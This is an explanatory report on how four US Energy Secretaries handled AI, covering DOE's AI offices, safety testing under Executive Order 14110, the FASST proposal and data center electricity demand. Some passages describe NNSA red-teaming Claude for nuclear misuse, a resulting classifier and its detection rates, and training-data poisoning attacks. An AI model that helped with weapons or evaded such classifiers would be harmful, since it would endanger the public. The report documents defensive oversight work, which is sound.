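# US Secretaries of Energy and artificial intelligence, from Rick Perry to Chris Wright

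## Rick Perry, Dan Brouillette and the department's first AI office

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds much of the country's research in the physical sciences, maintains its nuclear weapons and shapes its energy policy. Four secretaries have led it since AI became a federal priority: Rick Perry (March 2017 to December 2019), Dan Brouillette (December 2019 to January 2021), Jennifer Granholm (February 2021 to January 2025) and Chris Wright (since February 2025).

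AI came to DOE through its 17 national laboratories, most of which are run by contractors. The laboratories produce large scientific datasets that researchers can use to train AI models. In September 2025 they also housed the world's three fastest computers, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for DOE's nuclear weapons work, relies on simulation because it no longer explodes warheads to test them, and AI can speed up simulation.

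A secretary can open an office, convene advisers and set priorities largely alone, but only Congress can approve new money, and the White House can add or remove duties by executive order. Over 90 percent of DOE's funding goes to contractors, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), so most of the department's AI work happens in organisations the secretary does not run day to day.

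### Perry and the founding of AITO

Most of Perry's public record on AI dates from 2019. On 11 February that year, President Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which launched what the administration called the American AI Initiative. Perry later summarized the initiative as federal money for research, fewer barriers to innovation, AI training for American workers and support for American AI abroad, with a role for every agency. The order set priorities but provided no new money. The chipmaker Intel (2019) welcomed it as an important first step and asked for a national strategy that would earmark funding.

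On 7 May 2019, Perry published an article on CNBC's website under a headline that called on America to boost its dominance in AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Applauds President Trump's Action on A.I* (2019), a June statement on the White House's updated plan for AI research, also promoted the article. In the statement, Perry singled out partnerships between government and business as the pivotal part of the plan and announced an AI summit in Chicago for October. That year he also told the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board to form a working group on AI.

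The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) followed on 6 September. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) said the office was to be the "coordinating hub" for AI across the department. Perry said it would concentrate existing work and help American researchers access federal data, models and supercomputers. Its mission was to deliver AI tools faster, develop them on a larger scale, increase their effect on the department, and synchronise AI activities while widening DOE's partnerships.

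DOE's announcement included no budget for the office and described no power over AI spending by the laboratories or program offices. FedScoop's *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology's 'Golden Age'* has few details beyond the vision statement. According to its source, the office had nine staff, all on loan from other parts of DOE, and hoped to hire more as resources allowed. The office reported to Paul Dabbar, the under secretary for science. DOE also had a deputy under secretary for AI at the time, Dimitri Kusnezov. The Department of Energy's *AI@DOE* (2019), a newsletter from that month, mentions him but does not make clear how his job related to the new office.

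Perry talked a good deal about supercomputers at the California summit where the office was launched. He said the United States had ranked third in the world when he arrived, behind China and Switzerland, but that supercomputing funding had since risen 45 percent and the country again had the fastest machine, according to Nextgov's *Energy Unveils Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*. A supercomputer takes years to order and build, so the ranking probably owed as much to Perry's predecessors as to him. But the boast does show why he thought AI was DOE's business, since AI needs computing power and DOE had plenty of it.

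The department was committing far more to supercomputers than to AITO, which had nine borrowed staff. Less than a month before the office opened, NNSA signed a $600 million contract for El Capitan, a computer for weapons research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. El Capitan was to be one of three "exascale" machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second.

A week after the launch, DOE published a collection of praise for the office, *What They Are Saying* (2019). Four Republicans and one Democrat in Congress contributed, as did the directors of 13 laboratories. The compliments prove little, since people who depend on a department for funding can be expected to welcome its new office, but the details are more useful. Mike Witherell, the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mentioned more than a hundred research projects there that already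 used AI. The director of Princeton's plasma laboratory described using AI to forecast the disruptions that can halt a fusion reaction. The laboratories had started this work without AITO, which would have to show what a hub could add.

Its first showcase was the summit that Argonne National Laboratory hosted in Chicago on 2 and 3 October. The summit was the fourth in a series Perry had designed to introduce businesses to the laboratories, and DOE included AITO in the program alongside the researchers. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry and DOE Leadership to Host Fourth Innovation XLab Summit* (2019) listed Perry as the opening speaker and Brouillette, then his deputy, among the other officials taking part.

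### The speech to the National Security Commission

Perry made his fullest case for AI in early November 2019, weeks before he left office. He was speaking at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the prepared text.

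He began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and from which DOE's laboratories descend. Perry said it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had harnessed the atom first, and he believed AI had brought the country to a similar moment. He said China and Russia were trying to overtake the United States while crushing liberty at home, and that China was using AI to build a surveillance state. He argued that countries that behaved this way would use a lead in AI for the same purpose. He concluded that America had to win "an epic race for AI supremacy", and that DOE, with the world's two most powerful supercomputers, was well placed to help.

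Perry's case depends mostly on two premises that he didn't argue for. The first is that AI is a race in which the first to arrive keeps a lasting advantage. The bomb is an awkward precedent for that, since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the United States. The second is that government laboratories would be central to the outcome. Only a state could have built the bomb in the 1940s, but by 2019 private companies were training many of the leading AI systems. Perry partly acknowledged this when he gave AITO the task of expanding partnerships with the private sector.

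The speech also contains his best-known phrase on the subject, "technology triad". Perry said that just as the Manhattan Project had led to a nuclear triad of land, sea and air forces, today's strategy would forge a triad of exascale computing, AI and quantum technology. The analogy is loose, because the nuclear triad has three legs so that two survive if an enemy destroys one, whereas Perry's three technologies cannot replace each other. AI in particular is of little use without fast computers. The phrase has held up better as a guide to where DOE would put its effort, since the department gave AI and quantum a joint office in November 2025.

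Perry gave specific examples of how DOE already used AI. NNSA used it with supercomputers to simulate the design of new weapons and to maintain existing ones without nuclear tests. It also used AI to watch for other countries' nuclear tests and weapons programmes. Other parts of the department used AI to protect the electricity grid from cyber and physical attack. Later in the speech, Perry said he hoped AI would bring treatment for traumatic brain injury, better earthquake forecasts and larger harvests, and would end suicide among veterans, the opioid epidemic and energy poverty.

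Every danger Perry described in the speech came from a hostile government getting ahead in AI or using it against people. He did not discuss risks from AI itself, such as systems making mistakes in a weapons laboratory or a grid control room, or behaving in ways their makers did not intend. He also did not mention the electricity that AI would consume. These omissions are easier to understand given the audience and the date, three years before ChatGPT, but Perry was the secretary responsible for nuclear weapons and was talking about AI in nuclear weapons work.

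### Brouillette's year

Brouillette became secretary that December and kept Perry's office and direction. He made few statements of his own about AI. At the end of his term, the Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* still listed Perry's November speech among its news. The page also reported that Brouillette had visited Argonne and Fermilab, a physics laboratory also near Chicago, to learn about advances in AI. This is thin evidence of his views on the subject, and the announcements of 2020 are a better guide to what the department did.

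In March DOE planned to provide up to $40 million over three years for research on data, AI and machine learning at its scientific user facilities, the large instruments that it opens to outside researchers. In August the White House's science office, the National Science Foundation and DOE announced more than $1 billion in awards for 12 new research institutes. The institutes covered quantum information science as well as AI, and DOE was only one of the agencies involved, so the total isn't a measure of what the department spent on AI under Brouillette.

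The partnerships mostly dealt with emergencies. In August 2020 AITO announced the First Five Consortium, which would develop AI tools to help first responders save lives and property. The laboratories also took part in the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers looking for vaccines time on supercomputers.

AITO's ambitions grew over the same months. Perry had wanted to turn DOE into a world-leading AI enterprise. By the end of Brouillette's term, the stated vision was to make DOE the government's lead agency for all civilian use of AI, which would extend its role into other departments' territory. DOE also expressed a little caution in its 2020 newsletters, which Perry had not done in his speech. In February it told readers that AI's effects would depend on how wisely people used it, and in the autumn it warned that the data, models and algorithms behind AI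 themselves needed protection.

### AITO's directors and its dissolution

AITO had no permanent director for its first five months. According to ExecutiveGov, on 4 February 2020 Dabbar swore in Cheryl Ingstad, who had been in charge of bringing AI products to market at the manufacturer 3M and had earlier been an intelligence officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ingstad called it an honour "to lay the foundation" for the office.

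Pamela Isom became acting director in April 2021, early in Granholm's term, and director that August. She had been a deputy on the chief information officer's staff since 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021). Isom talked about "responsible and trustworthy AI", bias and fairness, whereas Perry had talked about speed and rivals. In an April 2022 interview, The Business of Government's *Insights from Pamela Isom, Director, Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* (2022), she described two teams. One reviewed the department's AI investments and looked for gaps, and the other handled partnerships and was writing a department-wide AI strategy.

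Isom had two tools for governing AI. The AI Advancement Council, set up that April, was to coordinate funding and make recommendations about the department's AI investments. The AI Risk Management Playbook, which she then planned to release in 2023, listed ways AI could go wrong and specific steps to prevent or limit the harm. It covered AI on devices in the field, such as drones, as well as systems in data centers. Isom also wanted teams independent of the developers to check the department's AI systems after they went into use. These plans were more concrete than the office's original idea of coordination. But she said in the same interview that DOE needed more people with the right skills, and that the budget "appears better in 2023", which implies it had not been good before.

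Isom stepped down on 9 September 2022, before she could spend the money. DOE told MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, that it had not announced a successor. It is unclear who ran AITO over the next fifteen months.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered DOE, through Executive Order 14110, to create an office for AI and other new technologies, and the department created the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET). DOE dissolved AITO that December, as a spokesperson confirmed in FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*. Much of AITO's work went to the Office of Science and the chief information officer. Bridget Carper, who held Isom's former post as deputy, became the official for responsible AI.

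Helena Fu, formerly of the National Security Council, became director of CET and DOE's chief AI officer, a post that the same order required. MeriTalk's *DoE Launches Critical Tech Office, Names Fu CAIO* (2023) lists the chief AI officer's duties as coordinating the department's use of AI, managing the risks and promoting innovation. CET had a wider remit than AITO, covering biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors as well as AI. Like AITO, it was a coordinating office, and Fu told The Hill in *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department* that it would do no research of its own.

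Fu's first public remarks in the job differed considerably from Perry's. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*, reported her testimony to a House committee the day after the announcement. She agreed that some foreign actors wanted to use AI to do harm, and said that American strength depended on domestic capabilities. She also argued that the country could not isolate its research, because working with other countries helped it avoid "strategic surprise". She mentioned red teaming, in which the laboratories attack AI tools to find out what might go wrong.

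A year later, with Trump about to return to office and likely to revoke Biden's order, Fu had an obvious reason to stress continuity. She pointed out in Latitude Media's *Urgency and purpose* that DOE had created its first AI office under Trump, and said CET expanded that effort "to technologies beyond AI". This is a fair description of what happened to AITO's coordinating role, but less so of the rest of its work, which had gone elsewhere.

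### A laboratory for "scientific superintelligence"

The web page of the Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office (AITO) became active again in the autumn of 2025. By October the office had a new mission, to establish a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". It planned to gather and clean data from all 17 laboratories and use them to train open-source foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It also planned to explore a "self-driving" laboratory to produce new data, and to share data with leading AI companies.

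The case for this rested on the success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that DOE helped to support. Scientists had been depositing protein structures there for fifty years, since 1971. The hope was to repeat that success in other fields. But the Protein Data Bank holds one kind of data in a consistent form, and DOE's own data lacked that consistency. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) lists fragmented sources, uneven quality and weak standards for combining data as problems.

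This probably did not amount to a revival of the office. The page listed no director. Ritankar Das, a founder of AI companies who had recently joined DOE as a chief technology officer for AI, led a team of two engineers and a senior adviser. The contact details began with "The Office of Placeholder" and gave the address of the renewable energy office. DOE's AI strategy, also from October 2025, listed 19 offices with AI work under way, including CET but not AITO. The compliance plan gave AITO no role either. Most likely, a small new team under Wright had taken over the old office's name and web page.

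On 20 November 2025 DOE announced a reorganisation that included a new office for AI and quantum, as the lawyers McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2025) reported. Four days later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up science with AI. It is not clear what became of the SSI Lab. The new office was on a much larger scale than AITO, which had nine borrowed staff. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to give the new office $1.2 billion, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank IFP.

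### Six years of coordination

On 17 December 2025 the DOE Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, put AI on its annual list of management challenges. It wrote that DOE "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for developing and using AI, and asked for common standards and a single system for managing data across the department. Perry had given AITO a similar job in 2019. A year before the 2025 list, the inspector general had called for department-wide data analytics and for progress on AI in DOE's intelligence office, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*.

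The inspector general's finding was milder than some coverage suggested, including MeriTalk's statement that DOE "lacks" a framework. The inspector general gave AI about a page in a survey of ten challenges, and noted that DOE was working on a strategy and a compliance plan. Under that plan, DOE has an AI Governance Board chaired by the deputy secretary, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and the director of CET as its secretariat. The board has to meet only once a year. Twelve days after the inspector general's report, the Department of Energy (2025) issued a policy on generative AI, which covers some of what a framework would.

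AITO had been closed for two years by then, so the report doesn't reflect on its staff, but it does count against the model of a single coordinating office. Between 2019 and 2025 DOE put one office in charge of coordinating AI, left it without a named director, closed it and started another. At the end of that period the strategy still described "uneven agency-wide adoption" and "persistent data silos". The inspector general's pages on cybersecurity suggest why. Some sites took direction from their local DOE office instead of the chief information officer in Washington, and some officials resisted headquarters' requests as "unfunded mandates". An AI hub without money or authority over the laboratories would probably meet the same resistance.

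Perry and Brouillette, who ran the department in AITO's first years, both later worked on the electricity supply that AI depends on. Perry co-founded Fermi America, which set out in 2025 to build a data center campus near Amarillo, Texas, with its own gas and nuclear power. Brouillette led the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, in 2024, when data centers were raising its members' demand forecasts.

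## Jennifer Granholm, AI safety testing and the FASST proposal

Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, had been secretary for more than two and a half years when AI safety became a formal part of the job. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave AI duties to over 20 federal agencies. Perry had worried about what hostile governments might do with AI, and the order also covered accidents and misuse by anyone, including the possibility that an AI model could help an amateur make a weapon. DOE was an obvious agency to investigate this because only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge whether an answer about them is dangerous.

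### The secretary's duties

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets a deadline for each of the secretary's main duties, counted from the day Biden signed it.

| Deadline | What the secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days), then yearly | Assess how AI could make energy infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks, and send the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security |
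| 27 February 2024 (120 days) | Start a pilot programme to train 500 new researchers by 2025 |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Publish a report on AI for the electricity grid, develop tools for building scientific foundation models, work with others on AI tools against climate risks, open DOE's computers to more partners, and set up the office that became CET |
| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | Write a plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate whether AI models could create threats, and carry it out as far as funds allowed |

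The July duty was the most demanding. A testbed is a facility where researchers can run rigorous, repeatable tests on a system. At a minimum, DOE's tools had to cover nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. They also had to work for "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities, meaning what models would probably be able to do soon. Granholm also had to develop guardrails against these threats, and could do the work only to protect against them. The restriction makes sense because a tool that measures how much a model knows about weapons could also help someone build a more dangerous model.

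Biden did not give DOE the power to make companies hand over their models, so the department depended on companies that volunteered. The Commerce Department was to collect reports from companies training the largest models, initially those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It only had to consult the secretary of energy about the threshold. DOE also had to pay for the testing plan with money Congress had already provided.

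### Testing models for nuclear risk

The AI company Anthropic volunteered its model Claude 3 Sonnet for testing, and NNSA began red-teaming it in April 2024, three months before the deadline, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. They later tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was to run through February 2025. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

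The arrangement exists because a private company can't easily judge the risk alone when much of what it would need to know is secret. That secrecy is also the arrangement's main weakness, because outsiders can't check the government's judgement. Anthropic did not give the results of the red-teaming when it later wrote about the project.

The September 2024 presentation *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* lists tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats among the department's work under the order. It also mentions testbeds and research on privacy with the National Science Foundation. It reports no findings, so it shows that the department had started on the July duty but not how well its tools worked.

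On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI. It required DOE, working with NNSA, to build the capacity to test AI models systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. DOE was to maintain classified and unclassified testing, including red-teaming, and arrange secure ways for companies to transfer their models.

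Other agencies were also testing AI, and DOE had to coordinate with them. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced that the two departments had agreed earlier in the year to cooperate on safety research and evaluation. In November Commerce's AI Safety Institute created a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). DOE and ten of its laboratories were founding members, including the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Commerce's institute chaired the taskforce, and DOE contributed its expertise.

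### AI in the energy system

DOE is the lead federal agency for protecting the energy sector, so its cybersecurity office was responsible for assessing AI's risks to critical infrastructure. The office sent an assessment to Homeland Security in January 2024 and published a summary on 29 April. Lawrence Livermore helped write it.

The authors identified ten broad uses of AI in energy infrastructure and thought AI could improve nearly every aspect of the sector. They sorted the dangers into four categories, which the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) lists:

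- Unintentional failures, in which an AI system makes a mistake without anyone attacking it.
- Attacks on AI. In a "poisoning attack", for example, someone alters the data used to train a model so that it learns the wrong behaviour.
- Hostile uses of AI, in which attackers use it as a weapon against energy systems.
- Compromise of the supply chain for AI software, so that a tool is unsafe before a utility installs it.

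A utility would need a different defence for each of these. Checking a supplier's software won't prevent mistakes by a sound model, and addressing both problems won't stop an attacker who has their own AI. DOE concluded that the sector needed regularly updated, risk-aware guidance on best practice. It warned of grid attacks and compromised supply chains if companies deployed AI "naïvely", Utility Dive reported. The department planned to hold listening sessions that summer and publish an updated assessment by the end of the year.

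In December 2024 GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the assessments that agencies had written for each infrastructure sector. The agencies had submitted them as required, but none of the assessments, including DOE's, fully addressed the six activities that GAO considers the foundation for assessing and reducing AI risk. These were first attempts, and agencies had 90 days to write them.

The public report on the grid also came out on 29 April, the first Monday after the deadline. It was much more hopeful than the risk assessment, which dealt with what might go wrong if grid operators used AI. Much of the report was a forecast of what AI could do for them. According to E&E News' *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid*, DOE's analysts argued that AI was needed to predict damage from floods and storm surges, find weak points in electricity infrastructure and coordinate faster recovery from disasters.

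### Tools for science and new researchers

Biden had asked for AI that could streamline permits and environmental reviews. DOE responded by working with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on PolicyAI, a testbed for language models that handle policy documents. The aim, according to Certrec's *DOE Announces AI Initiatives Enabling Cleaner Power Grid*, was to develop software to assist with reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. The software was meant to help officials, who would still make the decisions.

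In September 2024, DOE announced $68 million for 11 basic science projects, each involving several institutions. Researchers were to study how scientific foundation models improve as they grow, train models on data spread across institutions without exposing private information, and design hardware that uses less energy. Only $20 million was for fiscal 2024, and the rest depended on future decisions by Congress, according to the Department of Energy (2024).

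DOE also started the pilot to train researchers. The department's September presentation lists the pilot as under way but does not give the number of people trained, so it is unclear whether DOE reached 500. The presentation also mentions DOE's support for a National Science Foundation pilot that gave researchers access to computing. These programmes were useful but small compared with what the department wanted to do next.

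### What FASST would have built

On 7 May 2024 Deputy Secretary David Turk announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a foundation model like ChatGPT, but one that "speaks physics and chemistry". He said combining such a model with the laboratories' test facilities had "incredible potential", and that this was already happening, for example in fusion research at Lawrence Livermore. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reported the speech.

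DOE published a roadmap on 16 July. It divided FASST into four parts, which the September presentation explains in more detail.

The AI-ready data part of FASST would have turned DOE's classified and unclassified scientific records into what the department hoped would be the world's largest high-quality collection of data for training AI. This would have meant cleaning up the uneven data that DOE still listed as a problem in 2025. DOE planned to share the collection with partners, who could use it to train and test their own models.

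The computing part would have paid for a new generation of supercomputers designed for AI, with the networks and storage to move large datasets between them. DOE wanted these machines to use less energy and planned agreements with manufacturers to develop the technology, much as it had done when buying earlier supercomputers.

DOE would have used the data and computers to train "the world's most powerful integrated AI models for science". This third part of the proposal also had a safety purpose. DOE expected that building its own large models would help it predict and manage "emergent behaviors", abilities that large models sometimes develop and smaller ones lack. It could have examined these models throughout training, whereas NNSA could test Claude only after Anthropic had built it.

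DOE would have used the models for work on cancer drugs, batteries made from abundant materials, and national security. It also wanted to connect them to autonomous laboratories, where robots would run experiments chosen by the models and the results would become training data for better models.

### Granholm's own case

Granholm's statement in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was about benefits. She said AI "can help unleash breakthroughs in energy technologies" and improve national security, and that FASST would draw on the supercomputers and research facilities that DOE looks after for the country. She hoped FASST would enable technological breakthroughs for decades. The department, not Granholm, promised in the same release that FASST would promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy.

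She did not discuss dangers in that statement. Around the time of Turk's announcement, she had told Axios that AI's growing demand for electricity was a "problem", but the detailed warnings about weapons and failing grid software came from her department's reports and the officials responsible for them. Granholm's department did far more on AI safety than Perry's had, but she argued for FASST much as Perry had argued for AITO, saying that DOE had the computers and the laboratories and that the country should use them.

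### Should DOE build its own models?

Helena Fu, the director of CET, gave a more specific reason, telling Axios that FASST would take on problems "that the private sector won't be investing in or can't invest in". DOE needed models that had learned the language of biology, chemistry or physics, and some that worked with classified data, rather than another chatbot to recommend holidays or write essays.

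The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, since a company can't train a model on classified data unless the government lets it. It is weaker for batteries and medicines, where DOE's own success stories were partnerships with companies. A project with Microsoft had produced a new battery material that used 70 percent less lithium, and another with BridgeBio was looking for cancer drugs. These examples show that DOE could contribute, but also that businesses were willing to invest.

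DOE made a broader claim in a fact sheet quoted by Dabbs (2024) in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*. It said that the government's AI capabilities in some strategic areas "currently lag industry while foreign adversaries are investing in AI at scale", and that without FASST the country stood to lose its scientific edge. However, lagging behind industry is an equally good reason to buy from it. A better argument for FASST is that the government needs to understand models from the inside to judge whether they are safe, and it may not learn enough by renting a company's product.

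A more serious objection was that the proposed funding was too small. The White House had requested $455 million, less than the $600 million contract for the El Capitan supercomputer alone. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called FASST "arguably the most important AI initiative yet" from Biden's administration, but thought it would need tens of billions of dollars over five years to compare with private investment. A former congressional staffer told Axios that the laboratories had discussed that level of funding in a briefing the year before.

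Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, replied that using existing laboratories and scientists "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers' money. This is a fair point about buildings and expertise, but it applies less to the cost of AI supercomputers, which DOE would have to keep replacing as companies bought newer ones.

Kaushik also worried about security. If DOE held all the classified models in one place, an adversary would need only "a single point of attack" to extract the secrets used to train them. He did not think this ruled out FASST, but said DOE would need advanced cybersecurity and a system designed for security from the start. NNSA already had experience guarding some of the country's most sensitive information, but a model trained on many secrets is harder to divide into compartments than a set of files.

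FASST also risked some overlap with other agencies. The National Science Foundation already had a pilot to share computing with researchers, and Commerce had its AI Safety Institute. DOE's agreement with Commerce covered testing but not who should build public AI models. It was also unclear who would supervise DOE while it both developed powerful models and evaluated their dangers. Paul DeCotis of the consultancy West Monroe welcomed government leadership but told Utility Dive that AI needed "a sound and responsible governance and compliance structure".

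### The $12 billion that Congress did not provide

Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. That was over five times the White House's request each year, but below Kaushik's estimate.

The bill would have addressed some of the questions about governance by requiring the secretary to report to Congress every year on the programme's progress, findings and spending, and DOE to run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI's security risks. The senators also wanted a network of AI research clusters at DOE's existing facilities, a study of data centers' energy demand, and new FERC rules on using advanced computing to connect power projects to the grid faster.

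Even if the bill had passed, FASST would still have needed funding from a separate appropriations bill. An authorization only sets out what a programme may do and how much Congress may spend on it. FASST needed both bills in an election year, when the department was asking for a much larger role.

Meanwhile, on 12 September, DOE published its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), which asked for public comments on how to use its laboratories and work with outside organisations. Comments were due by 11 November, six days after Trump won the election, which left Granholm's team ten weeks to turn them into a plan. DOE does not seem to have published a summary of the responses.

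The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin left the Senate at the same time. Congress had also not passed a full budget for the year, and the stopgap bills it used instead generally fund existing programmes but not new ones. FASST had support from both parties, so it probably failed more because of timing and cost than because of opposition to the idea. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched ten months later, has similar aims.

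### What outlived the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the secretary's deadlines and the yearly duty to assess energy infrastructure, but it did not forbid DOE from continuing the work. Later that month Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order (Federal Register, 2025). The National Security Memorandum is a separate document. The policy database AGORA lists it as enacted (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024), but that is weak evidence that agencies still follow it.

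NNSA's work with Anthropic continued under Wright. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

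NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. False alarms matter much more there, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic dealt with these by having another system review flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

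In February 2026 a largely unrelated dispute disrupted the partnership. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. The episode exposed a weakness in voluntary testing, since a political quarrel over one contract could interrupt safety work that both sides had found useful.

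The TRAINS taskforce at Commerce also continued after the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. That month CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before release and in classified environments. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave it models with fewer safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do. Experts from across the government can take part through TRAINS, which gives DOE's laboratories a way to contribute.

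The National Security Agency (NSA) has since taken the leading role on cyber risks, which DOE had included in its own testing in 2024. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The NSA's director sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors. Developers still take part voluntarily. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had agreed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

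## Electricity for AI data centers under Granholm and Wright

A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city. US electricity demand had barely grown for over a decade when technology companies began asking utilities for connections on that scale. In 2024 Granholm thought the country could meet the new demand with clean power. She wanted the companies to add new supply along with their data centers and encouraged them to consider small nuclear reactors.

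Her advisory board reported that July that companies were asking for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years, faster than utilities can usually build the power plants and lines. It recommended that DOE bring the companies and utilities together, compare the costs of different power sources and find out how flexible data centers could be in their electricity use. A utility builds for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so a data center that can pause some of its work in those hours needs less new equipment.

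### How much electricity data centers use

In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4 percent of US electricity. It projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The 2023 figure is an average of about 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors, and the projection is an average of 37 to 66 gigawatts. These totals cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

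The researchers estimated how many servers and chips companies had installed, how much power each used and how much more was needed for cooling. The range for 2028 is wide mainly because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them. In 2025, the International Energy Agency projected use of 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts, which is within Berkeley's range for 2028.

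By 2026, data centers were drawing a lot of power from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., but forecasts of their demand were uncertain. PJM (2026) reported that data centers using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators at once on 22 July after a routine grid disturbance. That is almost a fifth of Berkeley's 2023 average for data center demand in the whole country. But Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM's planned purchase of extra power supply, initially 6,800 megawatts, could shrink to 630 because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads.

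### From Biden's order to Wright's list

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered DOE and the Defense Department each to find at least three federal sites to lease for AI data centers. Developers would pay the full cost of building and running the data centers and have to supply enough new clean power to match the electricity the centers used. Biden also wanted developers to assess the national security implications of AI models developed on the sites. The agencies were to choose developers by the end of June.

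Wright inherited a plan with deadlines but no chosen sites. He kept the idea of leasing land and widened the search. On 3 April 2025 DOE listed 16 possible sites, including weapons laboratories and former uranium enrichment plants, and asked companies how they would use them. It hoped to have data centers operating by the end of 2027. DOE land can suit data centers because many sites already have heavy-duty power lines, water and space.

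On 23 July Trump revoked Biden's order, including its clean power requirement. The next day DOE chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then asked for proposals for each site separately, including Paducah in November.

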